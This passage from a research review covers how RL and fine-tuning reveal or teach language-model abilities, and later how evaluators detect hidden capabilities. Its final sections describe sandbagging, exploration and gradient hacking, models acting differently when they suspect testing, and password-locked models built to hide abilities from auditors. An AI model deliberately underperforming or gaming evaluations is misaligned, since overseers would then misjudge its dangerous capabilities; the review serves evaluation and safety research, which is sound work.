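This is good evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500, but weaker evidence that memory explains the whole gain, because the arithmetic test differs from MATH-500 in other ways. Its answers are long decimals, so Wu and colleagues used a reward that gave partial credit for close answers. The habits that help with competition problems also may not help with arithmetic.

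Habit and memory are also hard to distinguish. Some of Qwen's answers to unfinished problems contained Python code, so the code may be part of a memorised solution. But Shao and colleagues found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which simple recall can't explain, though it stopped using code when they retold the problems with a different story.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of recall inside models. As Qwen was trained with incorrect rewards, it became better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the full text. Llama became worse at both. The researchers also copied internal activity from a Qwen model trained with flawed rewards into one without that training. This restored many correct answers, but only when they copied the activity at layer 20 or earlier. They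 conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of stored answers, and report that adjusting particular neurons there strengthened or weakened the effect.

But Yan and colleagues chose their examples by treating a question as leaked whenever the model's answer changed from wrong to right during training. Some of those answers may have improved for other reasons, so the experiments are stronger evidence of how the answers changed inside the network than of memory being the cause. On LiveMathBench, where leakage is unlikely, they saw a small gain, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suspect that training produced this gain by improving the format of the model's answers and bringing out abilities it already had.

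If memory is the main cause, the evaluator should trust the 70.8% score less than the 49.4% score. Testing the trained model on new problems of the same kind would help show whether it is, because a useful habit should carry over to them, unlike a memorised answer.

### Model strength

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations. They calculate an upper limit on the effect of clipping and argue that this effect is too small to teach a model anything useful. In their account, clipping makes a model more consistent, which does not always make it more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, so a leaked test in Qwen's training data can't be the only cause.

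Gupta and Joshi summarise this third explanation as model strength. Strength could matter because the same training can raise a stronger model's accuracy and lower a weaker model's. For example, training might make a model always give its most common answer. If the model previously answered a question correctly 60% of the time, its accuracy on that question would rise to 100%. If a weaker model gave the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, its accuracy would fall to zero.

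Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so much of what researchers believe about this kind of training may depend on the quirks of one model family. The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at a 2026 conference recommends that researchers include random or otherwise flawed rewards as a control. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to measure what a model could do with more training.

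### Narrow and broad sets of questions

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues showed in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (August 2026) that the gains also depend on the training questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations. Training on the mathematics problems reproduced the earlier improvement. With the chatbot prompts, the model barely improved on the MATH benchmark and got worse on problems from another mathematics competition.

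Clay and colleagues explain that random rewards on a narrow set of questions keep reinforcing the same few ways of answering. On a broad set, random rewards reinforce all sorts of behaviour equally, and the model's choice of words becomes more random. The two sets differed in both size and subject, so the experiment doesn't fully separate their effects. Subject is the more likely cause, because Shao and colleagues got their gains with a large set of mathematics problems.

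The same training damaged OLMo 3. With 10,000 mixed prompts, its scores on mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions all collapsed after about 400 steps. With 100 mathematics problems, its accuracy on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%, while general knowledge fell only from about 65% to 62%. Clay and colleagues say that whether narrow training helps or harms depends on the model's initial accuracy. This explanation fits Qwen better than OLMo 3. Since OLMo 3 started at 86%, making it more consistent should have preserved most of its correct answers, so something else must have gone wrong.

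A low mathematics score after such training would therefore be poor evidence that the original model was bad at mathematics, and evaluators could not detect the damage from the general knowledge score, which barely changed.

### Pass@1 and pass@100

Even correct rewards may do little more than make a model's existing successes more frequent. Researchers investigate this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each independent attempt, then:

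pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its questions. Ordinary scores usually correspond to pass@1. Consider an invented benchmark of 100 questions on which training has this effect:

| Number of questions | Chance of success per attempt, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 90% |
| 20 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% |

After training, the share of questions the model answers correctly on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 31% to 55%. The share it answers correctly at least once in 100 attempts (pass@100) stays at about 80%, because even a 5% chance per attempt is almost always enough to get one correct answer in 100. Training has made the model much more reliable on questions it could already answer, but it can't answer any new ones.

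Now suppose training also makes the model stop using the unusual approaches that solved the middle group, so that its chance of solving any of those 20 questions falls to zero. Pass@1 is then 54%, almost as high as before, but pass@100 drops to 60%.

Yue and others (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in this way. According to Clay and colleagues, the trained models did better when k was small, but the base models caught up as k increased. Yue and others concluded that this training mainly reduces the number of attempts a model needs to find answers it could already produce.

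A high pass@k can also come from luck. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 100, guessing has a 1% chance of being right on each attempt and a 63% chance of being right at least once in 100 attempts. Wu and colleagues saw Llama solve exactly one AIME 2025 problem, and its reasoning was faulty. A base model eventually catching up on final answers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, unless someone also checks the reasoning.

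### Longer training and partial credit

One reply to Yue and others is that reinforcement learning needs to run longer. Experiments by Clay and colleagues suggest when longer training would help. The researchers rewarded several models only for producing one exact film quotation and measured how often each model produced it before and after training.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
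| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for the first 40 steps and then learned the quotation almost perfectly, so a shorter experiment would have missed the improvement. A group of eight answers from Qwen2-7B had about a 25% chance of including at least one success to learn from, compared with about 4% for Qwen3-1.7B. Longer training could help Qwen3-1.7B too, but not a model that never produces the quotation. Longer training can also do harm when nothing outside the model checks the answers. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, models trained on rewards derived from their own outputs all collapsed by roughly 1,000 steps.

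Clay and colleagues argue that partial credit can overcome the limit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem that it solved in 3.92% of attempts. Rewarding only the correct final answer raised the success rate to 10.2%, while giving credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. With partial credit, the model also combined steps into solutions different from the reference.

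They present this as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour the base model almost never shows. But a success rate of 3.92% already implies a pass@100 of about 98% on that problem. The experiment shows that a better reward can make a rare success reliable, but not that the model gained an ability it had lacked. When Clay and colleagues first suppressed the right answer so thoroughly that the model never gave it, the success rate stayed at zero even with partial credit, although the model relearned some of the steps.

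Wu and colleagues' arithmetic test is better evidence that training can add capability. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the original model, though the original might have matched that result if given hundreds of attempts. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did not pass the best-of-16 mark even with correct rewards.

The distinction between adding abilities and making existing ones more reliable becomes less clear on long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently. It completes the whole task in about 0.1% of attempts and has about a 9% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (pass@100). If training raises its reliability on each step to 95%, it succeeds in 60% of attempts, and its pass@100 is almost 100%. The model can now complete a task it almost always failed before, without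 having learned any new kind of step.

An evaluator who wants to know how the released version performs on the first try should therefore use pass@1. Pass@k matters more if a user can make many attempts and recognise a success, for instance by running a program. Neither measure shows which problems a model can no longer solve. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, three models trained with self-generated rewards lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while their pass@1 stayed level or rose. Evaluators comparing two versions of a model should check the results question by question, because the average can improve even when the later version fails many tasks that the earlier one could do.

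## Does further training reveal an ability or teach it?

In the invented laboratory example, fine-tuning on 5,000 similar questions raised a model's score from 58% to 81%, which could mean that the training revealed an ability or that it taught one. The score before fine-tuning can't show which happened. On yes/no questions, a model without knowledge of the subject scores about 50%, but so can a model that has the knowledge and either hasn't identified what the evaluator wants or is deliberately hiding its ability.

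The difference between revealing an ability and teaching it matters most when outsiders can fine-tune the model. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that someone with few resources may be able to bring out an ability the model already has. Teaching a new one takes more information, which that person would first have to find. The researchers propose to tell the two apart by measuring how much information a model absorbs from its training data.

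### Counting the bits a model absorbs

The measure is based on the model's loss. For a single label, the loss is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A probability of 50% means a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 93% means a loss of about 0.1 bits. Excess description length (EDL) is then:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here n is the number of training examples, and ℓ₁ is the loss on the first example just before the model trains on it, ℓ₂ the loss on the second, and so on. L is the finished model's average loss on new examples of the same kind.

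The sum in brackets is the length of a message in which Alice sends the labels to Bob, who has the questions and an identical copy of the starting model. For each label, she sends just enough bits to correct the model's prediction, and then both train their copies on that label. The second term, n × L, is the number of bits she would need to send n new labels using the finished model. The difference is the part of the message that improved the model's predictions.

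In a hypothetical example, two models train on 1,000 yes/no labels, and both start at a loss of 1 bit per label and finish at 0.1 bits. The first stays at 1 bit for 20 examples and then drops straight to 0.1. Its message is 20 × 1 + 980 × 0.1 = 118 bits long, and subtracting 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 bits leaves 18 bits absorbed. The second improves evenly over all 1,000 examples, so its average loss is 0.55 bits per label, its message is about 550 bits long, and it absorbs about 450 bits. The two models have identical scores before and after training, but the second needed about 25 times as much information as the first.

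The two learners also differ in what happens when the training set grows:

| Training examples | Fast learner, total bits | Fast learner, bits per example | Steady learner, total bits | Steady learner, bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 0.900 | 0.2 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 18 | 0.180 | 4.5 | 0.045 |
| 500 | 18 | 0.036 | 113 | 0.225 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 0.018 | 450 | 0.450 |

Donoway and colleagues expect that when training reveals an ability, the bits per example fall as the training set grows. When training teaches a new one, the bits per example may rise for a while. One reason is that a new skill can involve many concepts, and the model can't generalise until it has seen most of them. If a task involves 100 equally common concepts, it takes about 520 random examples on average to see them all.

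Revealing an ability takes few bits of information because training only has to select which of the model's abilities to use. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4" or say that this is a simple addition problem. If the model assigns equal probability to eight readings of a task, a single example that fits only one of them provides the 3 bits needed to identify it.

The same paper previews experiments from a companion study, in which Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models learned arithmetic and reasoning tasks. The two patterns appeared as predicted, and EDL fell to nearly zero when the researchers shuffled the labels, which left nothing to learn. In the most useful experiment, they first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator. Training on a task that had looked like teaching then looked like revealing, and the information needed fell by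 a factor of about 10 to 100. This is a good test because the researchers knew the model already had the related skill.

### Door codes and answer formats

A small EDL shows that the model needed little information from training, but it doesn't show that the model already had the ability. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a building's four-digit door code. There are 10,000 possible codes, so the model has to learn only about 13 bits, and further repetitions of the code add nothing. The learning curve looks as if training revealed an existing ability, although the model could not have known the code. Donoway and colleagues judge EDL relative to how much the capability improved, but there is no common unit for comparing the improvement from learning a door code with that from learning algebra.

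The format of the answers can also distort the result. If the training answers all begin with "The answer is", a model that would have phrased them differently has a high loss at first, whatever it knows about the subject. It learns the phrase within a few examples. When the model also has to learn the subject from scratch, this quick early learning makes the bits per example fall before they rise, so a researcher running a short experiment could mistake teaching for revealing. Counting only the loss on the answer itself, such as the "62" in "The answer is 62", avoids this problem. That is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but separating format from substance is much harder in an essay or a laboratory plan.

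EDL also depends on the training procedure. A high learning rate may produce a better final model but worse predictions along the way, which changes both terms of the formula. An evaluator who compares two models should therefore use the same procedure for both, though it may still suit one model better than the other. The theory so far covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning.

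### Probes that learn the task themselves

Researchers who study the inside of models have argued for years about a similar problem with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal activity while the model's own weights stay fixed. If the probe does well, the information seems to be in the model. But the probe was trained on thousands of correct answers, so it may simply have learned the task from them.

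Hewitt and Liang objected in 2019 that a probe's score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model knows. They proposed a control task, in which every word gets a random label that can't reflect any knowledge of language. If a probe scored 97% on parts of speech and 95% on the random labels, memorisation could explain most of its success. If it scored only 60% on the random labels, it would be more credible that the model had the knowledge. Pimentel and others argued for more powerful probes, because a simple one can miss information that is present but hard to extract. Both positions are reasonable, since Hewitt and Liang were concerned with how easily the information can be used, and Pimentel and others with whether it is there at all.

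Even a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. A better test is to change the model's internal activity and see whether the output changes. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, did this with small image generators. They trained the models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then tested them on small blue ones. By adjusting a model's internal representations, they could get small blue circles much earlier in training than they could with the ordinary prompt. For part of the training, the model had an ability that ordinary tests would have missed. The images were only 32 pixels wide and the tasks were artificial, and Park and colleagues hypothesize that the result extends to large models but did not test this.

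With a large language model, researchers usually don't know which internal change to make, so they fine-tune it instead. Fine-tuning shows the model the correct answers, which brings back the problem with probes. *Probe with Participation Trophies*, by Mao, Yu and colleagues, suggests avoiding this by using reinforcement learning with rewards decided by coin toss. The same method raised some Qwen models' mathematics scores in earlier experiments.

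They prove that the rewards in such training carry no information about which answers are correct. Two training runs with the same starting model and the same random draws, but different answer keys, would produce the same answers, rewards and final model, because the training never uses the key. Any improvement must therefore come from what the model already contained, from the prompts, or from luck. The proof doesn't imply that the finished skill existed before training, since a model can still learn from the prompts and from its own answers.

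### What a model can reach

Mao and colleagues call the quantity they want to measure reachability. For a model M, a score J and a training budget B, it is:

Reach(M, B) = sup over P of E[J(P(M, B))]

P is any training procedure from a set the evaluator specifies in advance, including what data and feedback each procedure may use and when it stops. E is the average over random events in training, such as the sampling of answers. "Sup" is the highest value that any permitted procedure attains or approaches.

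The definition first averages each procedure's scores across runs and then takes the highest average, and this order affects the result. Suppose one procedure always scores 40%, while another scores 90% in a quarter of runs and 10% in the rest, for an average of 30%. Reachability is 40%, even though some runs reach 90%.

This definition completes the score S(M, T, A) from the first section by specifying what A allows when it includes training. Model potential, the performance after shared fine-tuning, is similar but uses one fixed training procedure. Nobody can try every permitted procedure, so experiments give only a lower limit on reachability. For example, the average gain from random rewards is a lower limit on what training can achieve without feedback about correctness.

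The main experiments used checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. The task was to solve computer-generated arithmetic word problems, with 800 for training and 200 for testing. A checkpoint trained on 462 billion tokens and one trained on 839 billion both solved 7 of the 200 test problems (3.5%). After 500 steps of further training with correct rewards, the best run from the earlier checkpoint scored 8.5%, and the best from the later one scored 55%.

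The difference is smaller when the runs are averaged, with about 5% for the earlier checkpoint's four runs and about 31% for the later one's. But every run from the later checkpoint scored higher than every run from the earlier one, so the result doesn't depend on a single lucky run. The checkpoints clearly differed in what further training could do, even though their scores had been equal.

The difference between the two checkpoints is less clear. They scored equally on their single most likely answer, but the later one may have produced correct answers more often when sampling several. If so, a pass@k test before training might have distinguished them without a reachability experiment. Progress was also uneven, as the next checkpoint in the series averaged 49% after training and the one after that only 17%.

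### Three stages of response

Mao and colleagues trained 37 OLMo-2 checkpoints with correct rewards and with random ones. They describe three stages: dormant, receptive and autodidactic (self-taught). The table shows one checkpoint for each stage, with average gains in percentage points.

| Stage | Checkpoint | Score before | Gain, correct rewards | Gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Early pretraining, 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
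| Receptive | End of pretraining, 3,896 billion tokens | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Autodidactic | 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 85.9 | 26.8 |

Mid-training is a later phase that uses smaller amounts of carefully chosen data. The researchers suggest that a receptive model has the relevant knowledge but can't yet combine it without guidance, whereas an autodidactic model mostly just needs to be told what kind of task it faces.

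The stages depend on the task as well as the model. The checkpoint that averaged 5% on arithmetic after training with correct rewards did much better on a different task, looking up where invented people live from a list of facts. Its score there rose from 3% before training to about 97% after. Calling that checkpoint "dormant" therefore only makes sense for a named task.

The evidence for the third stage is also weaker than the evidence for the second. Only three of the 12 mid-training checkpoints gained more than 10 points on average from random rewards, and the worst lost an average of 11.8. The mid-training data also included school mathematics problems, among them the training questions from GSM8K, and the test problems were modelled on GSM8K. The stronger response to random rewards may therefore partly reflect training on the test task. If so, it would still show what the model could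 reach, but it would be weaker evidence that capabilities in general develop through this stage.

### Two models that train on the same answers

When rewards are random, a model that gets more answers right will also have more right answers rewarded by chance. This might explain why random rewards help some checkpoints more than others, and Chen and colleagues base their account of random rewards on a related effect. To remove this difference, Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training, on the same answers with the same coin-toss rewards. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers. They trained both checkpoints on each set, with 16 runs for each combination of checkpoint and answer set.

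The table shows the average scores before and after. The last column uses a second scoring rule that ignores anything the model writes after it starts a new question.

| Answers written by | Model trained | Main scoring rule | Second scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining model | Pretraining model | 2.5% → 3.1% | 41.5% → 28.8% |
| Pretraining model | Mid-training model | 13.5% → 18.0% | 14.5% → 38.4% |
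| Mid-training model | Pretraining model | 2.5% → 5.4% | 41.5% → 21.2% |
| Mid-training model | Mid-training model | 13.5% → 27.2% | 14.5% → 39.3% |

By the main rule, the mid-training model improved more with either set of answers, and its best run reached 80%. But only one of the six preplanned statistical tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing. That test showed that when both models trained on the pretraining model's answers, the mid-training model's score changed more, whether up or down, than the other model's. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that the two models respond differently to the same material, but weaker evidence that one reliably improves more.

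A bigger problem is that the pretraining model often answered the question, then invented another one and answered that too, and the main scoring rule could score the answer to the invented question. Under the second rule, which avoids this error, the model's score rises from 2.5% to 41.5%, well above the mid-training model's. Much of the 79.5-point gain in the receptive stage may therefore have come from learning to stop after the first answer. If the trained models' average of 82% would be the same under both rules, the gain would be only about 40 points. The two checkpoints that both scored 3.5% may also have differed in how often they continued past the first answer.

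Neither scoring rule measures arithmetic alone. Fifteen of the random-reward runs in the main experiment finished above 50%, but all fifteen fell below 50% when only answers in the requested format counted, and many fell to zero. These models had improved at producing the right number while ignoring the formatting instruction. Anyone who wants to separate revealed ability from learned format has to choose a scoring rule before choosing the training.

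### The best run and the average run

Reachability is defined by average performance, but the paper's headline figures are the best results from several runs, which can be much higher. One mid-training checkpoint scored 21% before random-reward training. The best of its eight random-reward runs reached 82%, but the average was 22.5%, so by the definition random rewards barely improved its performance.

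The experiment with meaningless questions has the same gap. Mao and colleagues took a checkpoint that scored 20.5% and replaced its training questions with random tokens, but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs reached 68.5%, but only four runs gained more than 10 points, twelve lost more than 10, and the average fell to 17.5%. The experiment therefore isn't evidence that such training improves arithmetic on average. When the whole prompt was random, no run's score changed by more than 10 points. This is strong evidence that the prompt affects how much random rewards change a model, though the wholly random prompts also excluded digits and words such as "solve".

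Choosing the best run requires the answer key, even though the training did not use it. The paper proves that choosing one of N finished models adds at most log₂ N bits of information about the answers, which is 3 bits for eight runs and 5 for 32. It notes that a few bits can still change the score greatly, since one bit is enough to pick a perfect model over a useless one. It also warns that the best score depends on the number of runs and is neither an average nor a ceiling. The proof does not cover the researchers' use of the answer key to choose the learning rate and another setting after 1,224 exploratory runs.

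This is a fair treatment, although the abstract still leads with the best runs. Three bits are far too few to contain a method for solving arithmetic problems, and chance alone would very rarely raise a score from 21% to 82% on a 200-question test. The model that reached 82% must therefore have got most of what it needed from its earlier training and the prompts. The average shows how reliably the procedure brings out this ability, which it rarely did here.

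An evaluator can also count selection as part of the training procedure. "Train eight copies and keep the best" then has an average result of its own, provided the evaluator chooses the best copy on one set of questions and scores it on another. Choosing the best copy requires correct answers, so this procedure no longer entirely rules out teaching. But it is a realistic version of what someone with stolen weights and a small answer key would do.

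### Two kinds of change or one scale?

The distinction between revealing an ability and teaching it depends on what counts as already having the ability. An arithmetic question fully determines its answer, so in the strict information-theoretic sense, the answer adds no information. Mao and colleagues make this point and conclude that what matters is whether the model can extract the answer. But with no limit on effort, almost any system that can run a program could eventually find the answer, so every computable skill would count as present.

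Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, ties knowledge to work through the concept of grasp, which is the performance a system can reach with each amount of work when the amount of outside information is fixed. A chess expert sees at a glance what a novice can find only by long calculation, so the expert has the better grasp of the position even if both find the same move. Sunehag calls success by sheer effort "grind". On this view, training stores the products of earlier work so that later tasks take less work. Revealing an ability and teaching it both reduce the work needed for a correct answer, but they differ in how much information and work that reduction requires.

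The pre-teaching experiment supports the idea that teaching an ability and revealing it are two ends of a single scale. When the model learned a related skill first, the same task moved towards the revealing end, and the training it needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100, but not to zero. OLMo-2's checkpoints also became easier to train in uneven steps, and at different times for different tasks.

But the scale measures only how many bits a model needs to gain an ability, and two abilities that need the same number can come from different sources. The door code needs very few bits, yet the model has to get them from outside, because nothing in its earlier training would help it choose among the 10,000 possibilities. The same is true of an unpublished laboratory result or a password. Teaching a model facts like these is different in kind from revealing an ability. But there is probably no exact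 point at which revealing becomes teaching for skills that a model could piece together from what it has already learned, such as arithmetic or programming.

Most dangerous tasks need both skills and facts, so an evaluator will often learn more by measuring how much training the model needs than by deciding whether the ability was latent. In the laboratory example, the evaluator could record the loss on each of the 5,000 questions during the first pass and test copies of the model trained on 50, 500 and 5,000 of them. If 50 questions are enough to reach 80%, almost anyone with the weights could do the same. If the score is still rising at 5,000, the training data is an obstacle, and the developer should ask how hard it would be for someone else to assemble.

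## When does a failed test show that a model cannot do something?

A developer can't conclude that a model is unable to do a dangerous task just because it still fails after fine-tuning. The model may lack the skill, but it may also have had a poor prompt, refused, received too little training, or sandbagged, which means deliberately underperformed. Success is easier to interpret, because a model that breaks into a test network can evidently break into that network.

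*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of questions. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. Asking a model to translate French words like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not, because the prompt then supplies the ability. Nobody can try every reasonable prompt, so it is hard to show that a model does not possess a capability.

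### From "did not" to "cannot"

To conclude from a failed test that a model cannot do a dangerous task, an evaluator has to assume that the test resembles the task closely enough that failing the test implies failing the task. The evaluator also has to assume that nothing kept the model from scoring as well as it could, and that nobody who uses the model later will get better performance from it than the evaluator did.

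A short calculation shows how much depends on elicitation. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and let r be the probability that the evaluator's methods would reveal it if it were there. If a model without the ability always fails, then after a failed test:

P(has the ability) = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. If the evaluator's methods would reveal the ability 95% of the time when it is present, a failed test lowers that probability to about 5%. If they would reveal it only half the time, the probability is still about 33%. If the model can reliably hide the ability, the probability stays at 50%.

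### Tests without further training

Evan Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) sorts evaluations by what evaluators must assume about the model. For a direct evaluation, they must assume that the model isn't gaming the test, because nothing penalises a wrong answer and a model that recognised the test could choose its answers strategically.

Making the test more realistic may not solve this, because some conditions are easy to check and almost impossible to fake. For example, a model could behave well until someone showed it the factors of a certain 617-digit number. It could check the factors by multiplying them, but no evaluator could produce them for a test. More generally, a model could act as if it were being tested until it received very strong evidence that it wasn't.

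A model's beliefs about a test can affect its answers even without such a plan. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) gave the reasoning model Qwen3-32B 55 harmful requests, 500 times each, and searched its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. The model refused 35% of the time when there were no such remarks, 43% when it took the request for a test of its skills, and 80% when it took the request for a test of its safety.

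Those figures are only correlations. A more alarming request might cause both the remark and the refusal, so Zhuang and Aranguri inserted remarks themselves. For 52 of the requests, they took reasoning that didn't mention a test, replaced one sentence, and had the model continue from there 50 times.

| What the inserted sentence said the user might be testing | Refusals |
|---|---|
| "my ability to follow complex instructions" | 48.8% |
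| "me" | 58.7% |
| "my boundaries" | 60.4% |
| "my ability to refuse" | 70.7% |

The gap between the first and last rows is about 22 points, and a second model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, showed a similar pattern. But a sentence about the ability to refuse is also a hint to refuse, and the effect came mostly from a minority of the requests. Without the 21 most influential requests, the gap was under 5 points.

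The experiment measured willingness and did not directly measure skill. The result still matters for capability tests that count a refusal as a failure, because two evaluators could ask for the same dangerous information and get different scores if one phrased the request more like a safety test. Testing a version of the model without refusal training should remove much of this problem, though it wouldn't stop a model from sandbagging.

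### Tests with further training

Fine-tuning a model on the task makes it harder for the model to game the test, because training penalises bad answers. Hubinger thinks how much harder depends on the kind of fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning can be used when people can recognise success but can't demonstrate it. But it needs occasional successes to reinforce, so a model that can copy itself to another server, for example, could keep failing the test by never seriously trying, which researchers call exploration hacking. Evaluators could use human demonstrations to get the model started, but they often choose reinforcement learning because they have no demonstrations.

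Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem if the evaluator has many questions with known answers and randomly splits them into training and test sets. Training then shows the model correct answers even if it would not have produced them itself. To keep underperforming, the model would have to arrange its own workings so that training could not change them, which is called gradient hacking. Hubinger expects gradient hacking to be so difficult that these evaluations will stay reliable until models are well beyond human level, unless a developer lets a model edit its own weights or keep a record of commitments.

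Redwood Research is less confident, and worries more about mundane failures, such as having too few tasks, than about gradient hacking. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model sandbags only on collusion with other AI systems, and collusion is one of the test tasks, training doesn't address the sandbagging. Human demonstrations can also be poor examples for a model. On one benchmark of AI research, models checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did, so a model trained to work like a person might do worse than it otherwise would. Redwood Research concludes that how well elicitation works is a messy empirical question, which seems right.

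### An evaluator at least as strong as the attacker

Even a model that performs as well as it can on its own might do better with someone else's help. Redwood Research therefore argues that elicitation limits risk only if the evaluator replaces each person or system of concern with a substitute that is at least as dangerous. For human misuse, the substitute is a red team, people who play the attacker. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists likely to try the same thing, so if the team fails, the terrorists will probably fail too.

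A red team can't try everything that other people working on AI might try, and methods keep improving. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the evaluation when better methods appear, and add safeguards if the model looks more dangerous than before. A developer that has published the weights can also repeat the evaluation, but it can't recall the copies other people have downloaded.

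OpenAI faced this problem before it released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company's researchers trained gpt-oss as an attacker might, using reinforcement learning to make it as capable as possible in biology, with web browsing, and in hacking exercises. The resulting models still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" threshold in both areas. In biology, they were at most slightly ahead of other open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

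OpenAI's experiment is much stronger evidence than a direct evaluation would have been, because OpenAI had the computing power, data and expertise that most attackers lack. But it only supports the claim that similar efforts with 2025 methods would fall short. An outsider can keep trying for years, using newer training methods and tools that the experiment could not include.

### Models with a known hidden ability

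When a real model fails, nobody knows whether there was an ability to find. Researchers can estimate how often elicitation works by building models in which they know the answer. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to restore the good answers without using the password. A natural measure of success is:

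recovery = (score after elicitation − score without password) ÷ (score with password − score without password)

A model that scores 20% without the password, 70% with it and 60% after elicitation has a recovery of 40 ÷ 50 = 80%.

For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer contains so little information. Training on one subject also restored performance on others, even when each subject had a different password. But it worked poorly when the model had never learned to underperform on the training subject.

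The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. Models fine-tuned on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they did with the password, however many demonstrations they got. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the programming ability, but did much worse in mathematics when the model began by imitating one that almost never solved a problem. One would expect the same failure from exploration hacking, but here it happened without any strategy on the model's part.

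Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared more methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They used password-locked models and a harder kind that also had circuit-breaking, a defence that disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is missing. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), the study found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities but that steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the internal activity, could not. Only fine-tuning worked for writing code, so Hofstätter and colleagues recommended it.

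### An audit without the password

In those experiments, the researchers knew that every model was hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could work out which models were hiding something. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

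The auditors first had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them. They classified only one of the five correctly, missing Cedar and accusing all three benign models. One of these, Yew, was a copy, padded to look larger, of the small, trusted model they were using for comparison. They expected Yew to be more capable because it looked large, so its ordinary mistakes seemed suspicious.

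The auditors then had another 80 person-hours in which they could fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single correct demonstration from each test raised its scores so much that they identified it with confidence. They still got only two of the five right, slightly worse than the average from random guessing. Oak sandbagged only on a set of hacking exercises that involved tools, and the auditors ran out of time to train on tasks of that kind. Training Oak on other tests didn't help with the hacking exercises. The researchers later found that one hacking demonstration would have raised its score on them by about 35 points.

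Benign models sometimes improved as well. Baobab gained 10 points on a graduate-level science test, and the auditors still believed it was sandbagging. Even Oak's improvement is hard to interpret. The password raised its score by only 13 points, so the other 22 or so must have come from something else, such as practice with the tools. In noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% after one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same way and the model could copy the winning moves.

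An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to tell these causes apart. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on examples of the test itself, which removes sandbagging whether or not anyone has detected it. This makes sense for estimating risk, but it is less useful for finding out whether a model was being deceptive, which a developer would also want to know.

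### Changing a model's internal activity

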